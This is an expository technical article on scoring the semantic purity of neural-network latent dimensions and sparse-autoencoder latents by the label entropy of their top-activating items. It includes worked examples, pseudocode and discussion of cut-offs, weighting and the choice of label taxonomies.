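# Measuring the semantic purity of latent dimensions by the entropy of category labels

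## Latent dimensions, top-activating items and label entropy

Machine-learning models represent items such as pictures, words or films as lists of numbers, and each position in the list is a latent dimension. The dimensions are called latent because their meanings are learned in training rather than chosen beforehand. To test whether a dimension stands for one concept, researchers often take the items with the highest values on it and measure how mixed their category labels are, using Shannon entropy in bits. When the entropy is low, nearly all the items share a label, and the dimension counts as semantically pure.

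This test has no standard form. Its parts developed separately in document clustering, relational learning and the study of neural networks, and researchers still combine them in different ways, so it is safer to treat the test as a family of measures than as a single score.

### What a dimension looks like in practice

Film recommenders offer an easy example of latent dimensions. Many use matrix factorisation, which takes a table of users' film ratings and assigns each user and each film a short vector, typically of 20 to 100 numbers. It adjusts these numbers until the dot product of a user's vector and a film's vector is close to the rating that user gave the film. The calculation doesn't use genre, yet the first two dimensions were interpretable when Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) plotted Netflix films along them in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*. The first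 dimension had lowbrow comedies and horror films such as *Freddy vs. Jason* at one end, and serious films with strong female leads, such as *Sophie's Choice*, at the other. The second ran from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones. Both ends of each dimension were therefore meaningful. Koren et al. also warned that some dimensions may be "completely uninterpretable".

In *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017) ran GloVe, an algorithm that builds word vectors from word co-occurrence, on English Wikipedia and got 300 dimensions for 50,000 words. They then compared each dimension with 110 hand-made word categories, measuring how much the distribution of a category's words along the dimension differed from that of the rest of the vocabulary. Dimension 2 corresponded to the sciences, and dimension 45 to housing, rooms and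 the sciences. Dimension 6 was weakly connected to a great many categories and strongly connected to none. A second run from a different random start gave nearly the same patterns in a different order, so the patterns were not an accident of the random start, though the numbering of the dimensions is arbitrary.

In an image network, the dimension is usually a unit, a filter applied across the whole picture that gives a high value wherever the picture matches its pattern. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) describe a unit in a scene-recognition version of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Human raters took it for a window detector, while an automatic method matched it to a chequered texture, and a grid of window panes would fit both descriptions.

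### Why one dimension may carry several concepts

Dimension 45 is mildly polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines a polysemantic neuron as one that fires for many different *unrelated* features. Housing and rooms are related, so the dimension counts as polysemantic only because it also responds to the sciences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a more extreme example, a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. A dimension that responds to only one concept is monosemantic.

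One cause is the choice of axes. If a network stores two features along perpendicular directions, each aligned with a neuron, rotating those directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this rotation loses no information and that reversing it restores the original code. Zhou and colleagues applied random rotations to real image networks and found that the rotations destroyed the interpretability of single units but left the networks' ability to discriminate between images intact. A neuron can therefore be polysemantic even when the representation's underlying features are cleanly separated.

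The other cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues found that small networks trained on artificial data could do this if each feature was rarely active. Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest case, in which two on-off features share a single dimension with value h = f₁ − f₂. The value is positive when only the first feature is on and negative when only the second is. The scheme fails only when both are on, because they cancel. If each is on independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², and a simple nonlinear decoder recovers a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% when p is 0.01.

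In this example, someone who interprets the dimension only from its top items would miss the second concept. The items with the highest h all have the first feature and lack the second, so they look perfectly pure. The second concept is at the bottom of the ranking.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the crowding. It is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of a model they want to understand. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer vector h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the original as x̂ = W_D h + b_D. Training minimises

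‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term increases with reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of h, so minimizing the loss drives most of them to zero. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms. The entries of h are the SAE's latents, and each is a new dimension to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 latents on two language models.

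Researchers hope that each latent will be monosemantic, but the training objective has no term for concepts, and nobody has a list of the features a language model really uses to check the latents against. Karvonen and colleagues also describe a side effect of sparsity called feature absorption, in which a latent for "starts with S" might fire on 95% of the words that start with S but miss an arbitrary 5% because other latents fire on those words instead. People therefore still have to inspect the latents, either one at a time or with an automatic score.

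### Ranking items on a dimension

Researchers nearly always begin inspecting a dimension by running every item through the model, ranking the items by their value on that dimension, and looking at the highest. Şenel and colleagues' rationale is that people make sense of a dimension by trying to group its most distinctive words, which are the words at the extremes. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015) uses top-ranked words in an experiment called word intrusion. A judge sees four top-ranked words from a dimension and one from the bottom half of its ranking, and has to spot the odd one out. Judges did better on sparse vectors than on the dense vectors from which the sparse ones were derived.

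An analyst can define the top set of items by a count (the top 20), a percentile or a minimum activation, and the choice changes the result. Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, trained an SAE on film embeddings from a matrix-factorisation recommender and gave the latents names such as "comedy" and "horror". They then counted how many of the top 10, 20 and 50 films for each latent carried the matching genre label. For the comedy latent, all of the films did at every size. For the crime latent, the share fell from 80% to 75% to 52%, so the two latents look much more alike at 10 films than at 50.

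A threshold sweep recomputes a score while loosening the cut-off in this way. The score can fall along the sweep even if the dimension still matches its concept. Arviv and colleagues found that the crime latent for a second recommender favoured films that fitted the crime theme but lacked the label.

Their "semantic purity" is the share of the top set that matches a label the analysts have already assigned, and it doesn't involve entropy. A similar measure, the majority share, is the fraction of the top set that carries its most frequent label.

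### Shannon entropy

Entropy uses the whole mixture of labels. Imagine drawing one item at random from the top set and reading its label. If that label has share p in the set, Claude Shannon's measure of the surprise is log₂(1/p) bits. A label that every item carries is no surprise (0 bits), a label with a half share is worth 1 bit, one with a quarter share 2 bits, and each further halving adds another. Label entropy is the average surprise over the set:

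H = Σₖ pₖ log₂(1/pₖ) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of label k and labels that do not occur contribute nothing. With an even split between two labels, every draw carries a surprise of 1 bit, so H = 1. With an even split among four, H = 2. The table works this out for some invented top sets of 20 films.

| Films in the top set | Majority share | Label entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 comedies | 100% | 0 bits |
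| 10 comedies, 10 horror | 50% | 1 bit |
| 5 each of four genres | 25% | 2 bits |
| 12 comedies, 8 horror | 60% | 0.97 bits |
| 12 comedies, 2 each of four other genres | 60% | 1.77 bits |

The last two rows illustrate the argument for using entropy instead of majority share. Both sets are 60% comedy, so they have the same majority share, but one looks like a dimension with two meanings and the other like a comedy dimension with scattered noise, or perhaps a dimension with no clear second meaning. Entropy separates them, but it gives the two-meaning set the better score, which readers who mainly want to find a second concept may dislike.

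Entropy also does not depend on what the labels mean. A set of ten comedies and ten romantic comedies scores 1 bit, the same as a set of ten comedies and ten war documentaries. The maximum entropy for K labels is log₂ K, and dividing by it puts scores from different label sets on a common scale from 0 to 1.

### From document clusters to latent features

The calculation was used to evaluate document clustering before it was applied to neural networks. It serves as an external measure, which compares the clusters with category labels that the clustering algorithm never saw. Later authors cite Zhao and Karypis (2001), *Criterion Functions for Document Clustering*, for both entropy and majority share. Froud, Lachkar and Ouatik (2013) are among them, in *Arabic Text Summarization Based on Latent Semantic Analysis to Enhance Arabic Documents Clustering*, which clusters Arabic texts from 12 categories.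 They define a cluster's "purity" as its majority share, and its entropy as the formula above divided by the logarithm of the number of categories. They consider entropy more comprehensive because it covers all the categories in a cluster, not just the dominant one.

The two measures constrain each other. Entropy is the average surprisal of the labels, and the most common label has the lowest surprisal, so a cluster with majority share m has an entropy of at least log₂(1/m) bits. This bound can be used to check published tables. For one set of clusters, Froud and colleagues report an average majority share of 0.385 and an average normalised entropy of 0.127. With 12 categories, the normalised entropy would have to be at least 0.38 if both averages weighted the clusters in the same way, so either the weights differ or there is a mistake.

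In *Demystifying Relational Latent Representations*, Dumančić and Blockeel (2017) applied label entropy, previously used for whole clusterings, to individual latent features. Their data consisted of linked facts, such as which professor advises which student. Their method repeatedly clusters the people or objects under different notions of similarity, and each cluster becomes a feature that is true only of its members. A feature's label entropy is the entropy of its members' labels.

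They wanted to know why such features help a learning algorithm, and expected low-entropy features to make learning easier. On three of four datasets, all cases where the new features had helped, they found many more low-entropy features than in the original data. On the fourth, about terrorist attacks, high-entropy features dominated, and the new features had made models simpler but not more accurate. These results fit the expectation, though four datasets are not many. To decide whether a feature had a meaning, they looked for properties that a cluster's members had in common, rather than using entropy. They also thought that a high-entropy feature might work well for another task with different labels.

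Network Dissection, a method Zhou and colleagues developed in the same period, starts from images in which people have marked 1,197 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, it keeps the locations with the top 0.5% of activations and compares that region with the region of every concept. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together, and a unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04. Unlike entropy, this score penalizes a unit for the parts of the concept it misses, because the combined area includes them. A unit that fires on only one kind of dog scores poorly as a dog detector, even though its top set contains only dogs and so has an entropy of zero. Entropy does not measure recall, the fraction of all items with a given label that fall inside the top set.

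Label entropy can also be applied to a neuron or an SAE latent, as *FailSAE* (2026) does for a vision-language model. Unlike a cluster, which has a defined set of members, a dimension only ranks items, so the researcher must also choose a cutoff for the top set.

### When is a low entropy enough?

Low label entropy among a dimension's top-activating items describes only the labels on those few items. The claim that the dimension represents one concept is much broader, because it also covers how the dimension behaves on all the other items and how well the labels fit what the model has learned. When does low entropy in the top set justify that broader claim?

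Label entropy can understate or overstate a latent's semantic purity. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes an SAE latent whose top images share a white throat and black eyes, and notes that latents of this kind can group images from different classes. Such a latent could have high entropy over class names despite having one clear visual meaning. In a fashion recommender, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, found a latent whose top items all pointed to women's apparel but lay so far apart in the recommender's own embedding space that the latent had one of the lowest similarity scores of the 50 they examined. "Women's apparel" is a broad label in a clothing catalogue, so items can share it without having much else in common.

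The answer also depends on how strong a claim "represents" is meant to express. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. At the lowest, some decoder can predict the feature from the activations better than it could without them. At the highest, an account of the feature correctly predicts what the network would do in situations not used to build the account. Label entropy is calculated by observing which items activate a dimension, without changing anything inside the model, so on its own it cannot support a claim that the model uses the concept.

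## Computing the score for one dimension

Computing purity takes only a sort and some counting. The analyst needs each item's value on the dimension, one label per item and a list of cut-offs. Several small choices in the procedure can change the score a lot, and these choices differ between published studies.

### From activations to a purity curve

Each item first needs a single value on the dimension. A film in a recommender already has one, but a model that reads images or text usually produces a separate activation for every patch or token, which the analyst has to combine. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) trains a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 latents on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and chooses each latent's top images by its average activation over the patches of an image. *Towards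 Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead uses the maximum when it compares classes of butterflies.

Ranking photos by a latent's mean activation over patches can give quite a different top set from ranking them by its maximum. Suppose a latent responds to dogs' noses and each photo has 196 patches. A photo with an activation of 10 in one nose patch and 0 elsewhere has a mean of about 0.05, so it ranks below a photo that has no nose but an activation of 0.1 in every patch. Ranking by the maximum puts the photo with the nose first.

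The analyst then sorts the items from highest to lowest and keeps the first k. An SAE latent is zero on most items, so the first k can include many items tied at zero. If a latent fires on only 60 images, its "top 200" includes 140 images with a value of zero, in whatever order the sorting routine left them. Many datasets list their images one category at a time, so those 140 could easily all have the same label and make the latent look much purer than it is. Stopping at the last non-zero item avoids this. Shuffling the items before sorting is a weaker fix, which keeps the zero-valued images but makes their selection random.

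The last step is to count the labels, compute the entropy H and rescale it:

purity = 1 − H / log₂ K,

where K is the number of labels. Purity is 1 when the whole top set has one label and 0 when all K labels are equally common in it. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, used this formula on clusters of images. In pseudocode, for one dimension:

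```
input:  a[i]     value of item i on the dimension
        y[i]     label of item i, one of K labels
        cutoffs  for example 10, 50, 200, 1000

shuffle the items                      # so that ties fall at random
order = items sorted by a, highest first
for k in cutoffs:
    top = first k items of order
    H = 0
    for each label c that occurs in top:
        p = (items in top with label c) / k
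        H = H - p * log2(p)
    purity[k] = 1 - H / log2(K)
return purity
```

K must be the size of the whole label set, not the number of labels that appear in the top set. For example, a top set of 40 dogs and 10 cats has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so its purity is 0.78 if there are ten possible labels. If K counted only the two labels that appear, the entropy would be divided by log₂ 2 and the purity would be 0.28. A top set with a single label would then require dividing by zero, since log₂ 1 = 0.

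The same 40 dogs and 10 cats would score 0.93 if the label set had a thousand categories, so purities computed with label sets of different sizes may not be comparable, even though they all range from 0 to 1. The base of the logarithm does not affect purity as long as both logarithms use the same one.

The procedure scores only the high end of the dimension. For a dimension that also takes negative values, such as a factor from a matrix factorisation, the analyst can run the procedure again on −a to score the low end.

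### A worked example

Imagine 10,000 animal photos with ten labels, 1,000 photos for each. The maximum entropy is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. An analyst ranks the photos on one dimension and finds 40 dogs and 10 cats in the top 50. The entropy is

H = 0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) = 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits,

and the purity is 1 − 0.72/3.32 = 0.78. The other cut-offs work the same way.

| Top set | Labels | Entropy (bits) | Purity |
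|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 dogs | 0 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 40 dogs, 10 cats | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 100 dogs, 60 cats, 40 horses | 1.49 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 300 dogs, 200 cats, 150 horses, 50 of each of the other seven | 2.91 | 0.12 |

An entropy H is easier to picture as 2^H, the number of equally common labels that would give the same entropy. Here the values are 1 and about 1.6, 2.8 and 7.5.

The dimension still clearly favours dogs in the top 1,000, even though its purity there is only 0.12. Dogs make up 30% of that set, three times their share of the dataset. Purity is so low mainly because of the seven stray labels, which make up 35% of the set and contribute 1.51 of its 2.91 bits of entropy. A perfect dog detector would have a purity of 1 at every depth up to 1,000.

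A feature that covers only a handful of items can be pure without being very useful, so the number of items is worth recording with each score. To check for this, Dumančić and Blockeel compared the label entropy of their relational features with the number of instances each feature covered. Many of the low-entropy features covered about as many instances as the features in the original data, so small size did not explain their purity.

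### When majority share and entropy disagree

Majority share and entropy can even put top sets in opposite orders, as in these three top tens from the same ten-label dataset.

| Top ten | Majority share | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| 7 dogs, 3 cats | 70% | 0.73 |
| 7 dogs, 1 cat, 1 horse, 1 cow | 70% | 0.59 |
| 6 dogs, 4 cats | 60% | 0.71 |

The last set has the lowest majority share of the three, but its entropy is well below that of the set with seven dogs and three items from other categories.

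Tiffeau-Mayer (2026), in *External Clustering Validation by the Homogeneity-Parsimony Trade-off*, relates both measures to one family, the Rényi entropies:

H_α = (1/(1 − α)) log Σₖ pₖ^α.

As α approaches 1, this becomes Shannon entropy. Larger values of α give more weight to the dominant label, and in the limit the entropy depends only on the majority share m, with H_∞ = −log m. At α = 2, the entropy depends on the sum Σₖ pₖ², which is the probability that two items drawn at random, with replacement, have the same label. This sum is the same for the seven dogs with three strays (0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52) as for the six dogs and four cats (0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52), so the two sets tie.

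Neither order is the correct one. Choosing α means deciding how much a few scattered labels should count against a dimension, compared with a second common label. Printing the majority share next to the purity takes almost no effort and makes disagreements like this one visible.

### Weighting items by activation

Counting treats the first item in the top set and the thousandth as equals, even if the first has a far higher activation. The alternative is to replace each label's count with its total activation. For a top set S, the share of label c becomes

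p_c = (sum of aᵢ over items in S with label c) / (sum of aᵢ over all items in S),

and the entropy formula stays the same. Lim and colleagues compute label entropy this way over a fixed number of top images. They don't divide by log K, so their scores are entropies and not purities. Majority share takes the same weighting, as in the class purity of Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*.

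One advantage of weighting by activation is that the cut-off matters less, because items near the edge of the set usually have small activations and contribute little to the score. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) drops the cut-off because some neurons are much more specialised than others, so no fixed number of top images suits them all. Its score weights every image by activation, but it averages similarities between images and does not use labels.

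The drawback appears when a few activations are very large. In the top 1,000 of the worked example, suppose that ten of the dogs have an activation of 100 and the other 990 photos have an activation of 1. These ten photos alone raise the dogs' share from 30% to 1,290/1,990, or 65%, and purity from 0.12 to 0.41. The effective number of photos in the weighted average, commonly estimated as (Σa)²/Σa², is about 39 here.

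Whether this is a distortion depends on what the analyst wants to know. An SAE's decoder multiplies a latent's direction by its activation, so those ten photos do account for about half of what the latent adds to the reconstructions of these images. But a score of 0.41 would badly mislead someone who wants to know what it usually means when the latent is on. The simplest protection is to report the weighted and unweighted scores together. The formula also needs non-negative values, so it works for SAE latents with a ReLU but not for raw matrix factors, where positive and negative activations would cancel.

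*DisParQ* (2026), which looks for object parts in image models, uses activation weighting within each image. It computes the entropy of a concept's activation across the image's labelled parts and background, then averages over images. A concept that activates only on heads in half the images and only on wheels in the other half therefore scores zero, because its entropy is zero in every image. Pooling the activation over all the images before taking the entropy would give 1 bit if the two halves had equal totals. The paper calls its averaged entropy "impurity". It also reports a "purity" for the same concepts, based on the largest share that any one part has, so the two numbers need not add up to 1.

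### Turning the curve into one number

A sweep gives a purity for each cut-off, but ranking thousands of dimensions requires a single score for each dimension. One option is the plain mean, which is 0.615 for the four purities in the example. Another is the area under the purity curve, calculated by joining the points with straight lines and dividing the area under them by the width of the axis. The axis can be linear or logarithmic in the size of the top set. Many people would just report the purity at one cut-off.

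All of these are weighted averages of the same four purities. They differ only in the weights.

| Summary | Top 10 | Top 50 | Top 200 | Top 1,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.615 |
| Area, linear axis | 2% | 10% | 48% | 40% | 0.41 |
| Area, logarithmic axis | 17% | 33% | 33% | 17% | 0.63 |
| Top 50 only | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.78 |

On a linear axis, the range from 200 to 1,000 takes up 800 of the 990 units, so the result depends mostly on the loosest sets and hardly at all on the perfect top ten. A logarithmic axis gives equal length to equal ratios, so it weights the sets more evenly. With a single cut-off, the same dimension can score anywhere from 1.00 to 0.12, depending on which cut-off is used.

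The plain mean depends on where the analyst puts the cut-offs. If the top 20 and the top 30 are also all dogs and the analyst adds both to the sweep, the mean rises from 0.615 to 0.74, although the dimension has not changed. The logarithmic area rises from 0.63 to 0.66, and the linear area stays at 0.41.

An area also depends on where the range ends. At 10,000 photos the top set is the whole dataset, with ten equally common labels and a purity of zero. Extending the curve to that point lowers the linear area to 0.10 and the logarithmic area to 0.44, so an area is hard to interpret without its range. Jacquier and colleagues state the range when they summarise a different curve, the accuracy of a classifier given only the largest activations of each image. They average over 1 to 32 activations and explain that the curves have almost levelled off by 32.

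The top sets are nested, so the score also counts some photos more than once. The first ten photos belong to all four sets, and each makes up a tenth of the smallest set. In a plain mean of the share of dogs across the sets, a photo in the top ten has 126 times the weight of a photo at rank 900. Entropy isn't a simple sum over items, so this ratio doesn't apply exactly, but the top-ranked photos have a similarly large influence on the score.

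If a single number is unavoidable, the logarithmic area is probably the easiest to defend. But four purities fit on one line, and a reader can compute any of these summaries from them.

### The nearest published definitions

The closest published match to entropy-based purity with a threshold sweep comes from Tiffeau-Mayer, and it scores whole clusterings, not single dimensions. Its homogeneity score is

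h = 1 − H(label | cluster) / H(label).

The numerator is the average label entropy inside the clusters, weighted by cluster size, and the denominator is the label entropy of the whole dataset. If all K labels are equally common, the denominator is log K and h equals the size-weighted average of the clusters' purities. The clustering algorithm merges clusters that are closer together than a distance threshold. The sweep varies this threshold and computes h for each resulting clustering.

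Tiffeau-Mayer then plots h against a second score instead of against the threshold. This score, parsimony, falls as the clustering splits items with the same label among more clusters:

parsimony = 1 − H(cluster | label) / (log N − H(label)),

where N is the number of items. The area under this curve is the summary. A small synthetic test illustrates why the axis matters. It has three classes of 40 points each, which differ on one feature and not on a second. At a fixed threshold, clustering on both features gave the higher homogeneity, but it also broke the classes into more pieces. At equal parsimony, the informative feature alone usually did better.

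For a single dimension, recall can take the place of parsimony. The four top sets in the worked example contain 1%, 4%, 10% and 30% of all the dogs, and an analyst could plot purity against those figures. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* reports a single-cut-off score called Purity@k and a related measure, average precision, which is the area under a curve of precision (the share of the top set with a given label) against recall. The paper starts from each label and looks for the latent that predicts it best, whereas purity is computed by starting from a latent and counting the labels in its top set.

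*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) avoids cut-offs in another way. It takes 12 images from each of 1,854 object categories and computes η², the fraction of the variance in a dimension's values that category membership explains. Chance alone gives about 0.08. The score uses every image, but it measures something different from purity. If a dimension has the same high value on every dog and cat and zero on everything else, its η² is 1, even though its top set is an even mix of two labels.

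The name a study gives its score is a poor guide to which of these it computed. The "semantic purity" of Arviv and colleagues doesn't use entropy. *TopK Language Models* (2025) computes a "semantic entropy" for neurons, but from the similarity between tokens rather than from category labels. It takes the tokens that activate a neuron above a threshold, measures the similarity of each pair, sorts the similarities into bins and computes the entropy over the bins. A low value is meant to show that the tokens are related, but tokens that were all equally unrelated would also score close to zero, because every pair would fall into the same low-similarity bin.

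## Choosing the category labels

Purity measures how well a dimension agrees with one particular set of labels, so the same top items can get a very different score with a different set.

### Merging labels

In the worked example of 10,000 animal photos, merging the labels for dogs, cats and horses into a single label, "mammal", leaves eight labels, with a maximum entropy of 3 bits.

| Top set | Purity, ten labels | Purity, eight labels |
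|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The top 200 consists of 100 dogs, 60 cats and 40 horses, so all of it now has one label. In the top 1,000, mammals make up 65% and each of the other seven labels 5%, for an entropy of 1.92 bits. Nothing about the dimension has changed. (Strictly, this dataset's cows are mammals too. Adding them leaves seven labels and raises the last figure to 0.41.)

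Merging labels can also lower purity. An analyst who cares only about dogs might use two labels, "dog" and "other". Half of the top 200 photos are dogs, so the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two labels, and the purity is 0. Merging never raises the entropy, and here it reduced it from 1.49 bits to 1, but it reduced the maximum much more, from 3.32 bits to 1. The two labels are also very unequal in size. About 90% of 200 photos drawn at random would be "other", which gives a purity of about 0.53, so unequal label frequencies need a separate correction.

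### Dog breeds in ImageNet

Labels that are too specific can give a latent high entropy even when its images share a single concept. For example, ImageNet has over a million photos in 1,000 classes, and 118 of those classes are dog breeds. In 2024 Hugo Fry used ImageNet photos to train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's vision transformer, which is its image encoder. The dog latents had much higher label entropy than latents for other things, because the images that activated them most strongly included many breeds.

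The number of labels that cover a concept can greatly change a latent's purity score. Suppose a latent responds equally to all 118 dog breeds in ImageNet and to nothing else. Its label entropy is log₂ 118 = 6.88 bits out of a possible 9.97, so its purity is 1 − 6.88/9.97 = 0.31. An equally selective latent for ImageNet's five domestic cat classes would score 0.77.

Fry took the high entropy as a sign that the SAE separated the breeds poorly, although it did have a latent for Border terriers. The high entropy could equally be a sign that the SAE had learned "dog" as a concept. Label entropy cannot distinguish these explanations, and scores based on image similarity have the same problem. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, treat a low similarity score as evidence that a latent is abstract, so they expect "tennis" to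 score lower than "tennis racket". But a latent that activates on unrelated images would also score low, and they separately require each latent to be interpretable.

For their SAE, PatchSAE, Lim and colleagues took label entropy from Fry and added a second statistic to help distinguish latents that respond to related classes from those that respond to unrelated ones. Their entropy is the activation-weighted version described earlier, and the second statistic is the standard deviation of the top images' labels, treated as numbers. Related ImageNet classes often have neighbouring numbers, so a dog latent should have high entropy but a low standard deviation. A latent for the colour blue, which responds to all sorts of objects, should be high on both.

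The standard deviation of the class numbers works well for dogs. The breeds occupy numbers 151 to 268 in the usual numbering, so an even mix of all of them has a standard deviation of 34, against 289 for an even mix of all 1,000 classes. The statistic works badly for most man-made objects, because ImageNet lists them more or less alphabetically, with the abacus right before the abaya, a kind of robe. Bassoon, flute, oboe and saxophone are numbers 432, 558, 683 and 776, so a latent that responded equally to these four woodwinds would have a standard deviation of 130, nearly four times that of all the dogs. The statistic would be meaningless on a dataset with arbitrary numbering.

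### Scoring at several levels of a taxonomy

A more direct remedy is to compute purity at several levels of a taxonomy, such as breed, species and "mammal", and report the level that best suits the dimension. ImageNet already has a taxonomy because its classes are entries in WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings from general to specific.

A useful choice for the "best" level is the most specific one at which purity exceeds a fixed threshold, say 0.9. The perfect dog latent fails at the level of breeds and passes at "dog", so this rule gives the right answer. Choosing the level with the highest purity instead would nearly always favor the broadest labels.

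Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, use WordNet without entropy. They list the classes that activate a latent, find the smallest WordNet group that contains them all, and compute the latent's coverage, which is the fraction of that group's classes that activate it. Across all 40 layers of DINOv2, an image encoder, 479 of 491,520 SAE latents had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random vectors. In layer 36 alone, 90 latents completely covered a group of several classes. These groups included whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays.

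Olson and colleagues note two weaknesses of coverage. A latent that activates on a single class always scores 1, and one stray class can sharply lower the score of an otherwise coherent latent. If a latent for grey whales and killer whales also activated on one class of ship, the smallest group containing all three would be nearly all of ImageNet, and coverage would drop from 1 to about 0.003. Purity is less sensitive to stray classes because it is based on image counts, so a stray class with few images in the top set adds little entropy.

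A study can also measure which level of a hierarchy each latent matches. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* does this with iNaturalist, a dataset of wildlife photos that has a full biological taxonomy. It takes each latent's top 16 images, finds the lowest common ancestor of every pair and averages the depths. An average depth of 2 suggests a latent for several classes of animal within one phylum. The experiment used a Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested groups of latents, with five groups sized to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. The average depths, from the first group to the last, were 3.33, 2.92, 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06. Later groups tend to have more specific latents, but the trend is weak, and the first group, which has only three latents, doesn't fit it.

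The main weakness of the method is that a taxonomy's levels may not be comparable. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, wanted to group ImageNet classes by level and found WordNet unsuitable without changes. Some of its groups make little visual sense, such as "coverings", which includes both umbrellas and roofs. Its branch for dogs is 25 times the size of its branch for cats, so two labels at the same depth can differ greatly in how specific they are. Some entries have more than one parent, in which case a photo belongs to two labels at the same level and the label shares no longer add up to 1. Santurkar and colleagues rebuilt the hierarchy by hand. People asked to sort images into groups without seeing the groups' names did better with the rebuilt groups than with groups taken straight from WordNet.

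Choosing the label level after seeing the scores inflates the reported score. Suppose a meaningless dimension has a 5% chance of passing the threshold at any one level. If there were five independent levels, it would have a 23% chance of passing at least once. But the levels are related, since photos of the same breed are also photos of the same species, so the actual chance is between 5% and 23%.

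An analyst who merges labels freely can inflate purity far more than one who follows a taxonomy. Ten labels can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and at least one of these merges exactly the labels that occur in the top set. The analyst can therefore give a purity of 1 to any dimension whose top set doesn't contain all ten labels.

It is safest to decide in advance how broad the category labels will be. Otherwise, the analyst can choose the level of breadth using half of the items and compute purity on the other half. This removes the advantage of picking a level that scores well by luck. Broad labels still agree by chance more often than narrow ones, so the analyst should also compare the score with the one expected by chance at the same level.

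### Allowing degrees of similarity

In a taxonomy, dogs and cats share a label at one level and are as different as dogs and beetles at the level below. Ecologists, who use entropy to measure the diversity of species in a habitat, have a version that allows for degrees. Miller (2026), in *Similarity-Sensitive Entropy under Representation Change and Inference*, develops its mathematics. With Zₖⱼ for the similarity of labels k and j, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (interchangeable), the formula is

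H_Z = −Σₖ pₖ log₂(Σⱼ Zₖⱼ pⱼ).

The inner sum is the average similarity between label k and the labels of the items in the set. If all different labels have a similarity of 0, the formula gives Shannon entropy. If the similarity is 1 within groups of labels and 0 between them, it gives the entropy of the merged labels, so the "mammal" example is a special case.

Suppose instead that dogs, cats and horses have a similarity of 0.5 to one another. Their shares of the top 200 are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the inner sums are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.60. The entropy is 0.54 bits, between the 1.49 bits for separate labels and the 0 bits for merged ones.

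The entropy should now be divided by slightly less than log₂ 10 (3.32 bits), because ten partly similar labels cannot reach that value. *A maximum entropy theorem with applications to the measurement of biodiversity* (2009) proves that every similarity matrix has a well-defined maximum entropy. Here it is log₂ 8.5, or 3.09 bits, equivalent to 8.5 completely dissimilar labels. With this maximum, the purity is 0.82.

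Accounting for similarity between categories can change which of two sets looks more mixed. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) compares butterflies in the canopy and understorey of a rainforest. Accounting for taxonomic similarity reduced the understorey's diversity less than the canopy's, because the understorey had few large populations of different species from the same genus.

Someone has to choose the similarity values in the matrix. Any similarity between labels that occur in the set lowers the entropy, so an analyst who chooses higher values will measure the dimensions as purer. The measure also lacks a convenient property of Shannon entropy. Splitting a top set in two can never raise the average Shannon entropy of its parts, weighted by size, but Miller points out that it can raise their average similarity-sensitive entropy when there are three or more labels.

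### Colours, textures and styles

No level of an object taxonomy will help with a dimension that responds to something other than objects. In *Beyond Interpretability*, for example, the top images for one latent share a white throat and black eyes. Lim and colleagues found that many of PatchSAE's interpretable latents with high label entropy represented a shared style, and one of its latents responded to images containing the word "MILK".

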